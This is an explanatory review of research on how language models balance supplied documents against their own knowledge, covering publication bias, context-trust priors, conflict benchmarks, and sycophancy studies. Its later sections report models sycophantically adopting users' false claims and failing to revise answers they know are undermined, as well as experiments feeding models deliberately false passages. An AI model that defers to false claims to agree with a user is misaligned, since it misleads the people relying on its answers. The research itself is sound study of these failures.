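Most users choose documents for their relevance and don't mean to mislead anyone. Disclosure theory is about a sender who profits when the reader is too optimistic. Extreme skepticism would be misplaced towards a user who is deciding whether to take a treatment, because that user would be harmed if the model were too optimistic. Farina and colleagues paid senders to push guesses up, but 9% of senders in one group and 17% in another still held back their best balls when the urn was yellow.

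Choosing for relevance is also harmless as long as it does not depend on the results. A user who keeps only the trials with patients over 65 still has a fair sample of those trials. But a set can be one-sided without anyone intending it if a study's result affected its chance of reaching the model. A user might search for the "benefits" of a treatment, or collect the published trials of vilazodone without knowing that the negative ones never reached a journal. Most users act in good faith, which is a reason to start near the top of the table, but even a 10% chance that the documents were picked for being favourable lowers the 98.6% to 76%.

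A model could avoid warning too often by warning only when all the studies agree, but agreement is a poor trigger by itself. With the numbers used here, the model would warn about 88% of the picked sets and only one random set in twelve. But if 95% of a treatment's studies are favourable, a random set of five will be unanimous 77% of the time, and the model would warn most of the people who asked about it in good faith. The decision to warn would also have to depend on whether the user is about to act on the answer and on what is already known about the treatment. If all five papers find that insulin lowers blood sugar, for example, there is little reason to mention papers that might be missing.

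A model can't list studies it has never seen, but it can ask the user, "How did you find these?" Depending on the answer, the probability that the treatment works is nearer 57% or 99%. If the model can't ask the user, it can say that the studies make a strong case if they are the only ones and a weak case if someone selected them. It can also suggest where missing trials might be found, such as the FDA's records, which contained the missing antidepressant trials.

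The objection is right about precision. The pile of twenty and the even odds are invented, and a model that gave a figure of "60%" after reading five real papers would have no basis for that number. It can justify lowering its confidence and explaining why, but this will often be vaguer than the user would like.

Publication bias raises a harder problem, because a model that trusts the documents less may rely more on what it learned in training, which comes largely from published text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the result. Of the standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. The two groups may differ in what they set out to test, so selection may not explain the whole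 gap.

At those rates, five standard papers chosen at random would all be positive 82% of the time, and five Registered Reports less than 2% of the time. A unanimous set from a literature like the standard one is almost no evidence of whether the user chose papers for their results, because authors and journals had already selected for positive ones. The user could answer honestly when asked how they found the papers and still give the model a misleading set.

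Lee argues that language models inherit this bias and so expect too many experiments to succeed, but has not tested this hypothesis. Lee proposes giving models the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. Lee predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed, and that showing them only related successes will make their predictions worse.

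If Lee is right, the model's memory is not a neutral fallback, and its agreement with the five studies should add little support, since the model may have learned what it knows from those papers or from reviews of them. This does not make the studies themselves any stronger. A model that learned from them in training and then treats them as new evidence in its context counts them twice, much as context-aware decoding does.

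## The view that trust should depend on how often the context is right

Documents and a model's memory can both be wrong, and which is wrong more often depends on where the model is used. A company's price list is nearly always right about its own prices, while a web search may return jokes and outdated pages. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, published in October 2026, Pham Van and Tran argue that no rule fixed in advance can suit both settings. They want a system to start from an estimate of how often its context is right and then weigh the evidence about each source.

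Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, had proposed a similar idea called situated faithfulness, in which a model relies on a document or on its memory according to its confidence in each. They averaged a model's accuracy on right contexts with its accuracy on wrong ones, which in effect assumes that half of all contexts are right. Pham Van and Tran replace that fixed half with a number that the operator of a system can change.

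### Two candidate answers

Suppose a question has one true answer. The context supports one candidate and the model's memory supports another, though either may be missing. The prior on the context, written π, is the probability that an answer from the context is right in the setting where the model is used. A system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. The system should therefore give its most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise decline.

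For example, suppose the context always gives an answer and the model's memory is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the context is right. Suppose also that the two never give the same wrong answer, so they are right whenever they agree. The system then only has to decide what to do when they disagree. Its scores per 100 questions are:

| When the two disagree | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 50% | π = 75% | π = 90% |
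|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the context | −80 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Follow memory | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Decline to answer | 6 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 54 |
| Best of the three | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The best response to a disagreement between the context and memory depends on π. When π is 50%, the two agree on 30 of 100 questions. Among the other 70, the context is right on 20, memory on 30 and neither on 20. Neither answer is right more than half the time, so the system should decline to answer. When π is 25%, memory is right in 53% of disagreements, so the system should use memory. When π is 90%, the context is right in 78% of disagreements, so the system should use the context.

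Each of the first three rows follows a straight line, because a fixed rule has one average score on right contexts and another on wrong ones:

score = π × score on right contexts + (1 − π) × score on wrong contexts

A system that knows π can switch to whichever rule is best, so its score follows the highest line at each value of π. The highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve, which bends upwards. A fixed rule can match the curve where that rule is best, but it scores lower everywhere else.

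This argument assumes that settings differ only in π. The evidence a system sees in right contexts must look the same in every setting, and so must the evidence it sees in wrong contexts. Statisticians call this kind of difference between settings label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms.

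Evidence about one of the sources can raise the score further. Suppose the model's answers from memory are consistent, meaning the same every time it is asked, in 80% of the cases where its memory is right but only 20% of those where it is wrong. When π is 50%, memory is consistent in 32 of the 70 disagreements and right in 24 of those 32. If the system answers from memory in those 32 cases and declines to answer in the other 38, its score rises from 30 to 46.

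### Why the size of a disagreement does not settle it

Context-aware decoding increases the document's influence by a fixed amount, α. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that this over-corrects when the document and the model's memory already agree. The AdaCAD method instead sets α separately for each token, making it larger when the document changes the model's probabilities more.

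AdaCAD measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the token probabilities with and without the document, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. With natural logarithms, the result ranges from 0 when the two sets are identical to about 0.69 when no token has a nonzero probability in both.

AdaCAD fixes the problem it was designed for. Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to agree with the answers Llama-3-70B gave without them. The model's accuracy was 88.2% with ordinary decoding, 64.0% with context-aware decoding and 86.4% with AdaCAD. But most of their question-answering tests used passages known to contain the right answer, so those tests did not measure accuracy when the passage is wrong.

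The divergence is symmetric, which means that it stays the same if the probabilities with and without the document change places. Suppose a model is choosing between Paris and Lyon as the capital of France, with these invented probabilities:

| Document | Paris without it | Paris with it | α | Paris after AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, says Lyon | 90% | 20% | 0.28 | 9% |
| True, says Paris | 20% | 90% | 0.28 | 96% |

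The same α makes the model more wrong in the first row and more right in the second. Pham Van and Tran prove that if the size of a disagreement has the same distribution whichever source is right, no rule that uses the size can beat the best rule that ignores it. If the context is wrong in most conflicts, and right no more often than memory, moving towards the context as the disagreement grows cannot raise the score.

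Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the distributions match. In practice, large disagreements might be more common when the context is wrong, so the claim needs testing.

### Testing the rules on GRACE

GRACE is a benchmark that Pham Van and Tran built from Wikidata, a public database of factual statements. Each question comes with a small group of these statements as context, in four versions: one with the statements that lead to the answer, one with a needed statement missing, one with the answer replaced by a wrong one, and one with both the right and the wrong answer. One wrong context contains the statement that Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*. The model's answer without any context is the same in all four cases, so any difference in score comes from the context.

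They compared thirteen existing methods on 675 questions, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Some of the Llama results were:

| Method | Right context | Missing fact | Wrong context | Both answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| FaithfulRAG | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 | 37.2 | 14.2 |
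| Context-aware decoding | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

GenRead ignores the supplied context and answers from text that the model writes itself. Astute RAG reads the context but starts from the model's own knowledge. Wrong contexts do little harm to these two methods, but both fail to make good use of correct ones. None of the thirteen methods did well with both correct and wrong contexts.

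AdaCAD scored higher than any other method when the context was right. But on the 267 questions that Llama could answer without a context, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the context was wrong, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary prompt. As with context-aware decoding, most of the extra wrong answers came in cases where the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

Pham Van and Tran also recorded α at the first token of each answer. It averaged 0.284 on right contexts and 0.335 on wrong ones. A higher α was therefore a weak sign that the context was wrong, yet AdaCAD gives the context more weight as α rises. Among wrong contexts, α was 0.345 when Llama's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. This supports the claim that α does not show which source is right, but the comparison leaves out conflicts in which the context is right and the model's memory is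 wrong. AdaCAD also scored worse on wrong contexts when the first-token α was higher, but this pattern disappeared when Pham Van and Tran averaged α over the whole answer.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found the same weakness with other questions and four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, AdaCAD and three similar methods gave the right answer less than 3.5% of the time. Ordinary decoding also gave it only 1% to 5% of the time.

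Jiang and colleagues propose comparing the model's confidence with and without the passage. If the model's top token is more probable without the passage, their method moves the answer back towards the model's memory. Otherwise, it moves the answer further towards the passage. This raised accuracy on those questions to between 16% and 33%. In the Paris example, it would give Paris 51% with the false document and 97% with the true one. Confidence helps show which source to trust, but a model can be confidently wrong, and the method doesn't account for how often passages are right in a given setting.

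### Knowledge notes and a stated prior

Pham Van and Tran's own method combines evidence about the model's knowledge with a value of π that the operator chooses:

1. The model sees the question and context and writes up to eight knowledge notes, which are short factual statements that confirm, contradict, add to or connect the statements in the context. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
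2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. Software turns the estimate into "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model then reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. As a two-voiced reader, it reports separately what the context says and what it knows, notes any conflict and draws a conclusion.
4. A small classifier, called the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the candidates that come from the context for π, and gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds one half.

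The wording in step 2 depends partly on how useful a note is. A useful note needs only a 67% chance of being true to be worded as "I am confident", so the phrase overstates the estimate.

The adjustment in step 4 is another multiplication of odds:

adjusted odds = selector's odds × (odds of π ÷ odds of the share of right contexts in training)

One context in four was right in the selector's training data, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose the selector gives the context's answer a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If the operator sets π to 50%, the odds triple to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the system can give the answer. If the operator sets π to 10%, the probability falls to 18%. The adjustment is exact for the context's answer if label shift holds and the selector's probabilities are accurate. It doesn't change the probabilities of candidates from memory, although these ought to fall as the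 context becomes more trustworthy.

With π set to 25%, the true share of fully right contexts in GRACE, the method scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. Most of the gain came from the notes, since removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. When the context was wrong but Qwen's memory was right, Qwen answered correctly 67.0% of the time with notes, but only 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its knowledge.

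The two-voiced answers also warned users about conflicts. When the context was wrong, Qwen with an ordinary prompt gave a wrong answer with no warning 69.2% of the time. The new method reduced this to 11.1%, but it also reported a conflict 12.7% of the time when the context was right. Pham Van and Tran did not test whether people notice these warnings or act on them.

### Where the gains vanish

When nearly all contexts are right, following them is close to the best policy. Pham Van and Tran mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and set their method's π to the true share of right ones each time. With Qwen, the method led the best alternative by 25.8 points when a quarter of the contexts were right, 21.3 when half were, and 3.5 when 90% were. The 3.5-point lead was too small to be statistically clear. An operator would have to guess the share, but on the full GRACE data Qwen's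 score changed little for any π between 10% and 50%.

The method also needs a model that knows something about the subject. On 1,000 questions about housing law, Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time. With π at 25%, the method scored 2.0, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4. The method's best score was 8.8, with π at 99%, which was still below the ordinary prompt's.

A model's knowledge may also be out of date. When the context was right, Qwen scored 16.1 points lower with the method than with the ordinary prompt on questions about the owners, leaders and members of organisations, partly because it sometimes answered with an old fact from memory instead of the current one in the context.

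A further test used ClashEval, which pairs questions with web documents; 89% of the documents had altered answers. With Llama, the method scored −29.1, better than the ordinary prompt's −40.2 but well below GenRead's −9.5. GenRead did well by ignoring the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions. The selector had learned from database statements and was too overconfident on ordinary prose for a sensible value of π to correct its estimates. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

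### What π leaves out when someone chose the documents

Pham Van and Tran recommend a π of 0.9 or more when the context is "curated and trusted". That makes sense for a company handbook that someone has checked for accuracy. But if a user picks five favourable studies from twenty, all five can pass the same check even though, under the earlier assumptions, the treatment has only a 57% chance of working. The accuracy of the documents is a poor guide to π here, because π concerns the answer the documents support.

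An operator who knew that users picked every upload this way could set π to 57% and be right on average. But most operators will have a mixture of users, and one value of π cannot describe how picking changes the meaning of different sets.

Suppose all users once uploaded five studies at random, but half of them now pick five favourable ones from twenty. Given five favourable studies, the odds that the treatment works should fall from 69 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, a 45-fold drop. Given four favourable studies and one unfavourable, the odds should stay at 12.7 to 1, because a user who picks would never have uploaded that set. Changing π multiplies the odds of every answer from the context by the same factor, so it cannot lower the first odds 45-fold and leave the second unchanged.

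The label shift assumption fails here. If the treatment does not work, a random set of five documents is unanimously favourable 0.2% of the time, but this rises to 38% when half the users choose their documents. Unanimity is then much weaker evidence that the treatment works, just as a symptom is weaker evidence of a disease once it becomes common among healthy people. The model's notes are unlikely to help, because its memory may have the same gaps as the upload.

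Someone also has to supply π, the share of contexts that are right. Pham Van and Tran leave estimating it from unlabelled cases to future work, but Lipton and colleagues show how to do this when label shift holds. Suppose a checker approves 80% of right contexts and 30% of wrong ones, and approves 40% of the contexts in a new setting. The share of right contexts must then be 20%, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.4. The calculation needs many cases, and it fails if the checker approves right and wrong contexts equally often. This would happen with one-sided sets of true studies if the checker tested only whether each study is accurate.

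Another approach is to estimate how reliable each source is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this without human fact-checking. The method collects every source's answers to the same questions, takes a vote on each answer, gives more weight to sources that agree with the winning answers, and repeats the process. This can expose a source that often contradicts reliable ones. But five sources that all support the treatment would raise one another's weight, and a sixth that reported an unfavourable trial would lose weight for disagreeing. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) relies on people to set the reliability scores. Even a perfect score for each publisher would not show why the user chose these five papers.

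### Adding selection to the model

To cover selection, the decision model would need a second prior, on how the documents were chosen, and a way to calculate how likely each method of choosing was to produce the set. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, provide such a calculation for journals. They multiply the ordinary probability of a result by the chance that a study with that result reaches publication, then divide by the overall chance that a study of that treatment does so:

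probability of a published result = probability of the result × chance of publishing it ÷ overall chance of publication

The overall chance of publication depends on whether the treatment works, so this correction can change the conclusion. Andrews and Kasy used replications in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. Suppose journals publish every favourable study of the treatment and one in 30 of the others. Then 98.6% of published studies will be favourable if the treatment works, and 92.8% if it does not. Each favourable study therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 instead of 2.3. Five drawn at random from the journals raise the probability that the treatment works from 50% to 58%.

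Under the same assumptions, four favourable studies and one unfavourable would lower the probability to 20%. Unfavourable studies rarely reach print, so finding even one among five suggests that there are many more. In the earlier example, where the user did the selecting, a mixed set was instead more convincing than a unanimous one. A model therefore has to consider who did the selecting and how, and cannot apply a standard discount to every set that might be selected.

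The strength of selection also varies between fields. Andrews and Kasy estimated that studies finding a significant loss of jobs from minimum wages were about three times more likely to be published than studies with insignificant results. For the effect of deworming on children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to appear in the collection they examined, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection. Such estimates require many studies or a set of systematic replications, which a single upload doesn't contain.

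*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for a reader who does not know how someone chose what to reveal. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a reader may also not realise that the speaker's procedure matters, or know what possibilities to consider, until after the message arrives.

Even with a better probability, the system would still have to decide what to tell the user. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it should say that the treatment works at either 57% or 98.6%, because both are above one half. If a wrong "yes" loses four times as many points as a right one gains, it should say "yes" only above 80%. It would then answer for five studies drawn at random and decline for five picked from twenty. But simply declining is of limited use to someone deciding about treatment, and the scoring gives no credit for explaining that other studies may exist.

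## How far models follow documents against what they know

Developers need to know how much weight models already give to documents, whichever of the three views is right. Researchers have measured this since at least 2021, mostly by showing a model a document that contradicts the answer it gives without one and counting how often it changes its answer. Models change their answers anywhere from rarely to nearly always, depending on how convincing the document is, what the model has already said and what the prompt asks for.

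### The experiments of 2021 to 2024

An early method, entity substitution, replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same kind, as in NQ-Swap. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used it on versions of T5, a Google model, that they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They altered the passages for questions the model had answered correctly, then asked again. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered that it had fought Germany. Models trained on Natural Questions, a widely used question set, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, while those trained on NewsQA, a set about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Larger versions of T5 kept the original answer more often.

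When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on passages that contained the answer less often, it relied more on memory. In effect, it had learned how much to rely on passages from how useful they had been in training. Adding altered passages to the training data nearly eliminated the model's reliance on memory. Among answers that matched either the memory or the passage, the share from memory fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions.

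A single passage is also much less likely to override a model's memory than several passages are. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested a model that reads many passages together, which is closer to what happens when a user uploads ten papers. When the passages reliably contained an answer, less than 3.6% of the model's answers on Natural Questions and less than 8.5% on TriviaQA came from memory.

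Both of these studies trained small models for the task, whereas most people now use general chat models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight general models and argued that substitution produces passages too clumsy to believe. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument gives itself away. They instead had ChatGPT write a fluent new passage that contradicted the model's answer, and kept only questions on which that answer was stable. They also varied how many passages supported each side. The table gives the share of answers that came from memory, leaving out cases where the model was uncertain:

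| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 gave up its answer about nine times in ten when it was given only opposing evidence. When it was given one supporting passage and two opposing ones, it kept its answer half the time. The order of the passages also mattered. Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when the opposing passage came first.

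ClashEval (2024) altered facts in web documents by varying amounts. Models replaced a correct answer with the altered one more than 60% of the time, but did so less often as the alterations became more extreme.

These tests relied mainly on altered or invented documents. Kortukov and colleagues instead took questions that models had answered wrongly and gave the models real documents containing the right answer. Three openly available models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. But they often replaced it with another wrong answer. Llama 2 7B switched to the right answer 77% of the time on average, and to a different wrong answer 21% of the time.

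Models more often kept a wrong answer from memory when the document happened to mention it. Asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl half-time show, a model answered Beyoncé and kept that answer after reading that Coldplay had headlined with Beyoncé as a guest. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 kept its wrong answer 1.4% of the time, and 12.5% of the time when that answer was added after the words "Unrelated text". As in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, models kept their remembered answers most often when something in the context supported them, and a set of documents that all contradict the model's answer provides no such support.

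### The task and the conversation

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but newer ones follow documents at least as readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested three different situations. In the first, the model sees a document and answers. In the second, it gives its own answer before seeing the document. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use.

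To test this, Jeripity Venkata put 450 factual questions to five models, with one false sentence as the document. For the second situation, the model's own earlier answer stood in the conversation, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed. The last column comes from a smaller run of 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The figures show how often each model gave the false answer:

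| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

All five models followed the document essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only that document. This instruction therefore made a larger difference than anything else in the study for every model except DeepSeek. DeepSeek also gave neither answer in about a quarter of the cases in the middle column.

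The models knew the right answer to only 40% to 62% of the questions, so the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. Knowledge did help models resist the false sentence once they had already given an answer. In the second situation, Claude followed the false sentence 95.3% of the time on obscure subjects and 71.7% on famous ones. Telling Claude or GPT-5.5 "You said" followed by its answer, without a real earlier turn, had much less effect.

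The low figures in the last column are hard to reconcile with the result from Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 kept its own answer only 33.7% of the time despite an instruction to ignore a plausible passage. Differences in the prompts and documents could explain this. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned of errors, and a bare sentence is easier to dismiss than a realistic passage. Five published studies would be more like the passage, and a user who uploads them and asks whether the treatment works neither warns of errors nor tells the model to ignore the studies.

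Sun and colleagues also gave models two passages, one agreeing with the model's belief and one contradicting it, and asked for an answer based on both. A correct response had to report both answers and explain the disagreement. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. So even when the passages openly disagree, a current model may not tell the user.

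Models can follow advice just as uncritically. AssistedDS, a 2025 benchmark of data-science tasks, gives models documents with helpful or harmful guidance on analysing the data. Models often applied the harmful guidance, and adding helpful documents often did not fully offset its effects.

When a model grades deference to documents, its own knowledge can distort the score. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a grader, sometimes marked down answers that were faithful to a false passage. One passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended motor oil. The expected answer was "yes", but GPT-4o failed a response that said so because the response also repeated the dangerous advice. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

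### The same false claim from different sources

Sycophancy is a model's excessive readiness to agree with its user. The usual explanation is that people rate agreeable answers highly, and training on those ratings teaches models to seek approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another explanation for cases where a model accepts a user's factual mistake. They argue that the model updates on the user's claim as it would on any new information in its context, but gives the claim too much weight.

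Their October 2026 paper tests two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the suggestion tempting, they chose the one another model rated most likely. They then varied only the source of the endorsement, which could be the user, a friend, a professor, a standard textbook or several independent sources. In one version, the model called a look-up tool that returned the wrong option.

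Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the tool was especially influential. When a user reported the tool's result, most models followed it nearly as often as when it came from the tool itself. However, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or other third party.

In another test, the prompt stated that the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed its false suggestion more often as the stated accuracy rose. That is the right direction, as a worked example shows. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer an 80% chance of being right and the suggested one 10%. Suppose also that the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Bayes' rule then gives:

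| Stated accuracy of the source | Model's own answer, after the suggestion | Suggested answer, after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 20% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% |

A model that switches its answer when the source has been right 90% of the time is reasoning well, even if the suggestion turns out to be false. Shapira and colleagues likewise say that an update should be judged by the support available at the time. Not every switch in the experiment is therefore a failure, and the clearest failures are switches prompted by an unsupported guess.

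They also had the user and another source each back a different wrong answer. When models changed their answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if models change their answers mainly to agree with the user.

The last of these tests changed who would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the model in some prompts that the user would read its reply and might respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases. Because the models might simply have ignored the information about the audience, the researchers added a second decision to the same prompt. One choice earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while the other always earned 0.4. The better choice depended on the audience, which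 let the researchers check that models used the information when it mattered.

The private grader makes it less likely that the models were flattering a particular listener. Training on human approval could still have created the tendency, since a trained tendency can persist without further reward.

### The trade-off between resisting and updating

A developer might try to fix sycophancy by making a model harder to move. Shapira and colleagues tested what else this would change, using equal numbers of questions the model had got right and wrong. For the first group, the suggestion was wrong, and for the second it was right. They measured how often each model adopted the suggestion:

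| Model | Suggestion from the user | Same suggestion from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it also rejected many correct suggestions from the credible source. Half of that source's suggestions were correct, and Opus 5 adopted so few overall that it can have adopted at most 54% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem and adopted at least 96% of the source's false suggestions.

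Opus 5 also treated the two sources much the same, with a gap of only six percentage points between a user's guess and a textbook or expert. An ideal model would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second. However, the models had no way of knowing that the experiment made its credible sources wrong half the time, which a source with a good record would not be.

Simple remedies that reduced models' agreement with the user also reduced their adoption of suggestions from credible sources. A prompt telling models to be less agreeable had both effects, although it mentioned only the user. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 across the four frontier models and 0.90 for two small open models, where the remedies also included adjusting the model's internal activity.

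### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviours might rise and fall together without sharing any machinery. To find out, Shapira and colleagues removed the parts of a model that supported sycophancy and checked what happened to its other updating. This requires access to the weights, so they used the two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure was:

1. Collect 512 exchanges in which the model gave in to a user, by adopting a wrong answer the user suggested or dropping a right one the user doubted. Collect another 512 ordinary exchanges to protect.
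2. For each weight w, estimate how setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model finds a response less probable. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, the weight times the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed.
3. Set aside the weights that matter most to the ordinary exchanges. Of the rest, set to zero the 1,000 whose removal should do most to make giving in less likely. This is about one weight in ten million.
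4. Test the pruned model on claims from experts, reference works and tools, none of which appeared in the first step.

On new questions, Llama went from giving in to the user 57.4% of the time to 37.5%, and Qwen from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model made almost no difference. Most scores on unrelated tests changed little, though Qwen lost 3.6 points on a broad test of academic knowledge.

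The pruned models also responded less to reliable sources. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the answer it supported. A rise of 0.69 in the log-odds doubles the odds.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
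| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |

Pruning reduced the effect of users' mistakes in both models, but it also reduced the effect of reliable corrections. In Llama, it cut the effect of a mistake by 35% and that of a correction by 53%. In Qwen, it did more good than harm, cutting the effect of a mistake by 42% and that of a correction by 25%.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, and a set chosen for plain factual recall shared about 1%. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but a method might be able to separate them. It is unknown whether the same holds in much larger models.

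### Models that will not change their answer

An experiment from August 2026 seems to point the other way. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when new facts undermine it. Its conversations use invented words, so a model can't rely on trained knowledge. In a simplified example, the rules are that kitylus are normally atools and that atools normally glow. Deraw is a kitylu, so a model should conclude that Deraw glows. If the next message says that Deraw is not an atool, the model should withdraw that conclusion.

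Software generated 900 such conversations with 18,390 questions and worked out the right answer at every step. Sadhu and colleagues then looked at points where a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the "yes" with its accuracy after a fact that undermined it. The table shows the difference in percentage points for two kinds of problem, general rules with exceptions and properties that pass down a family tree of categories:

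| Model | Rules with exceptions | Family trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

On the first kind of problem, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its answer, but only 3.5% of the time when the fact undermined it. It almost never changed a "yes" to a "no". Having Qwen3-32B work through the problem before answering, known as extended thinking, nearly removed the gap. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 67 points.

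Models often recognised that a fact counted against their answer but kept the answer anyway. After each new fact in these problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" 95.4% of the time but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. This recognition may be shallow, because Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in judging a fact's effect fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when the researchers asked about the effect before asking for the answer.

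### Why the results can both be right

Shapira and colleagues gave models a sentence containing an answer that they only had to repeat. In DERELAB, the new fact doesn't include an answer, so the model must work out that one link has broken and that the conclusion no longer follows. The pruning study has some evidence that this difference matters. Before pruning, a reliable source that gave the right answer raised that answer's log-odds in Llama by 6.14, while a source that only cast doubt on Llama's wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's log-odds by 1.84. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different answers, but the first change was also larger in Qwen, at 24.86 compared with 17.20.

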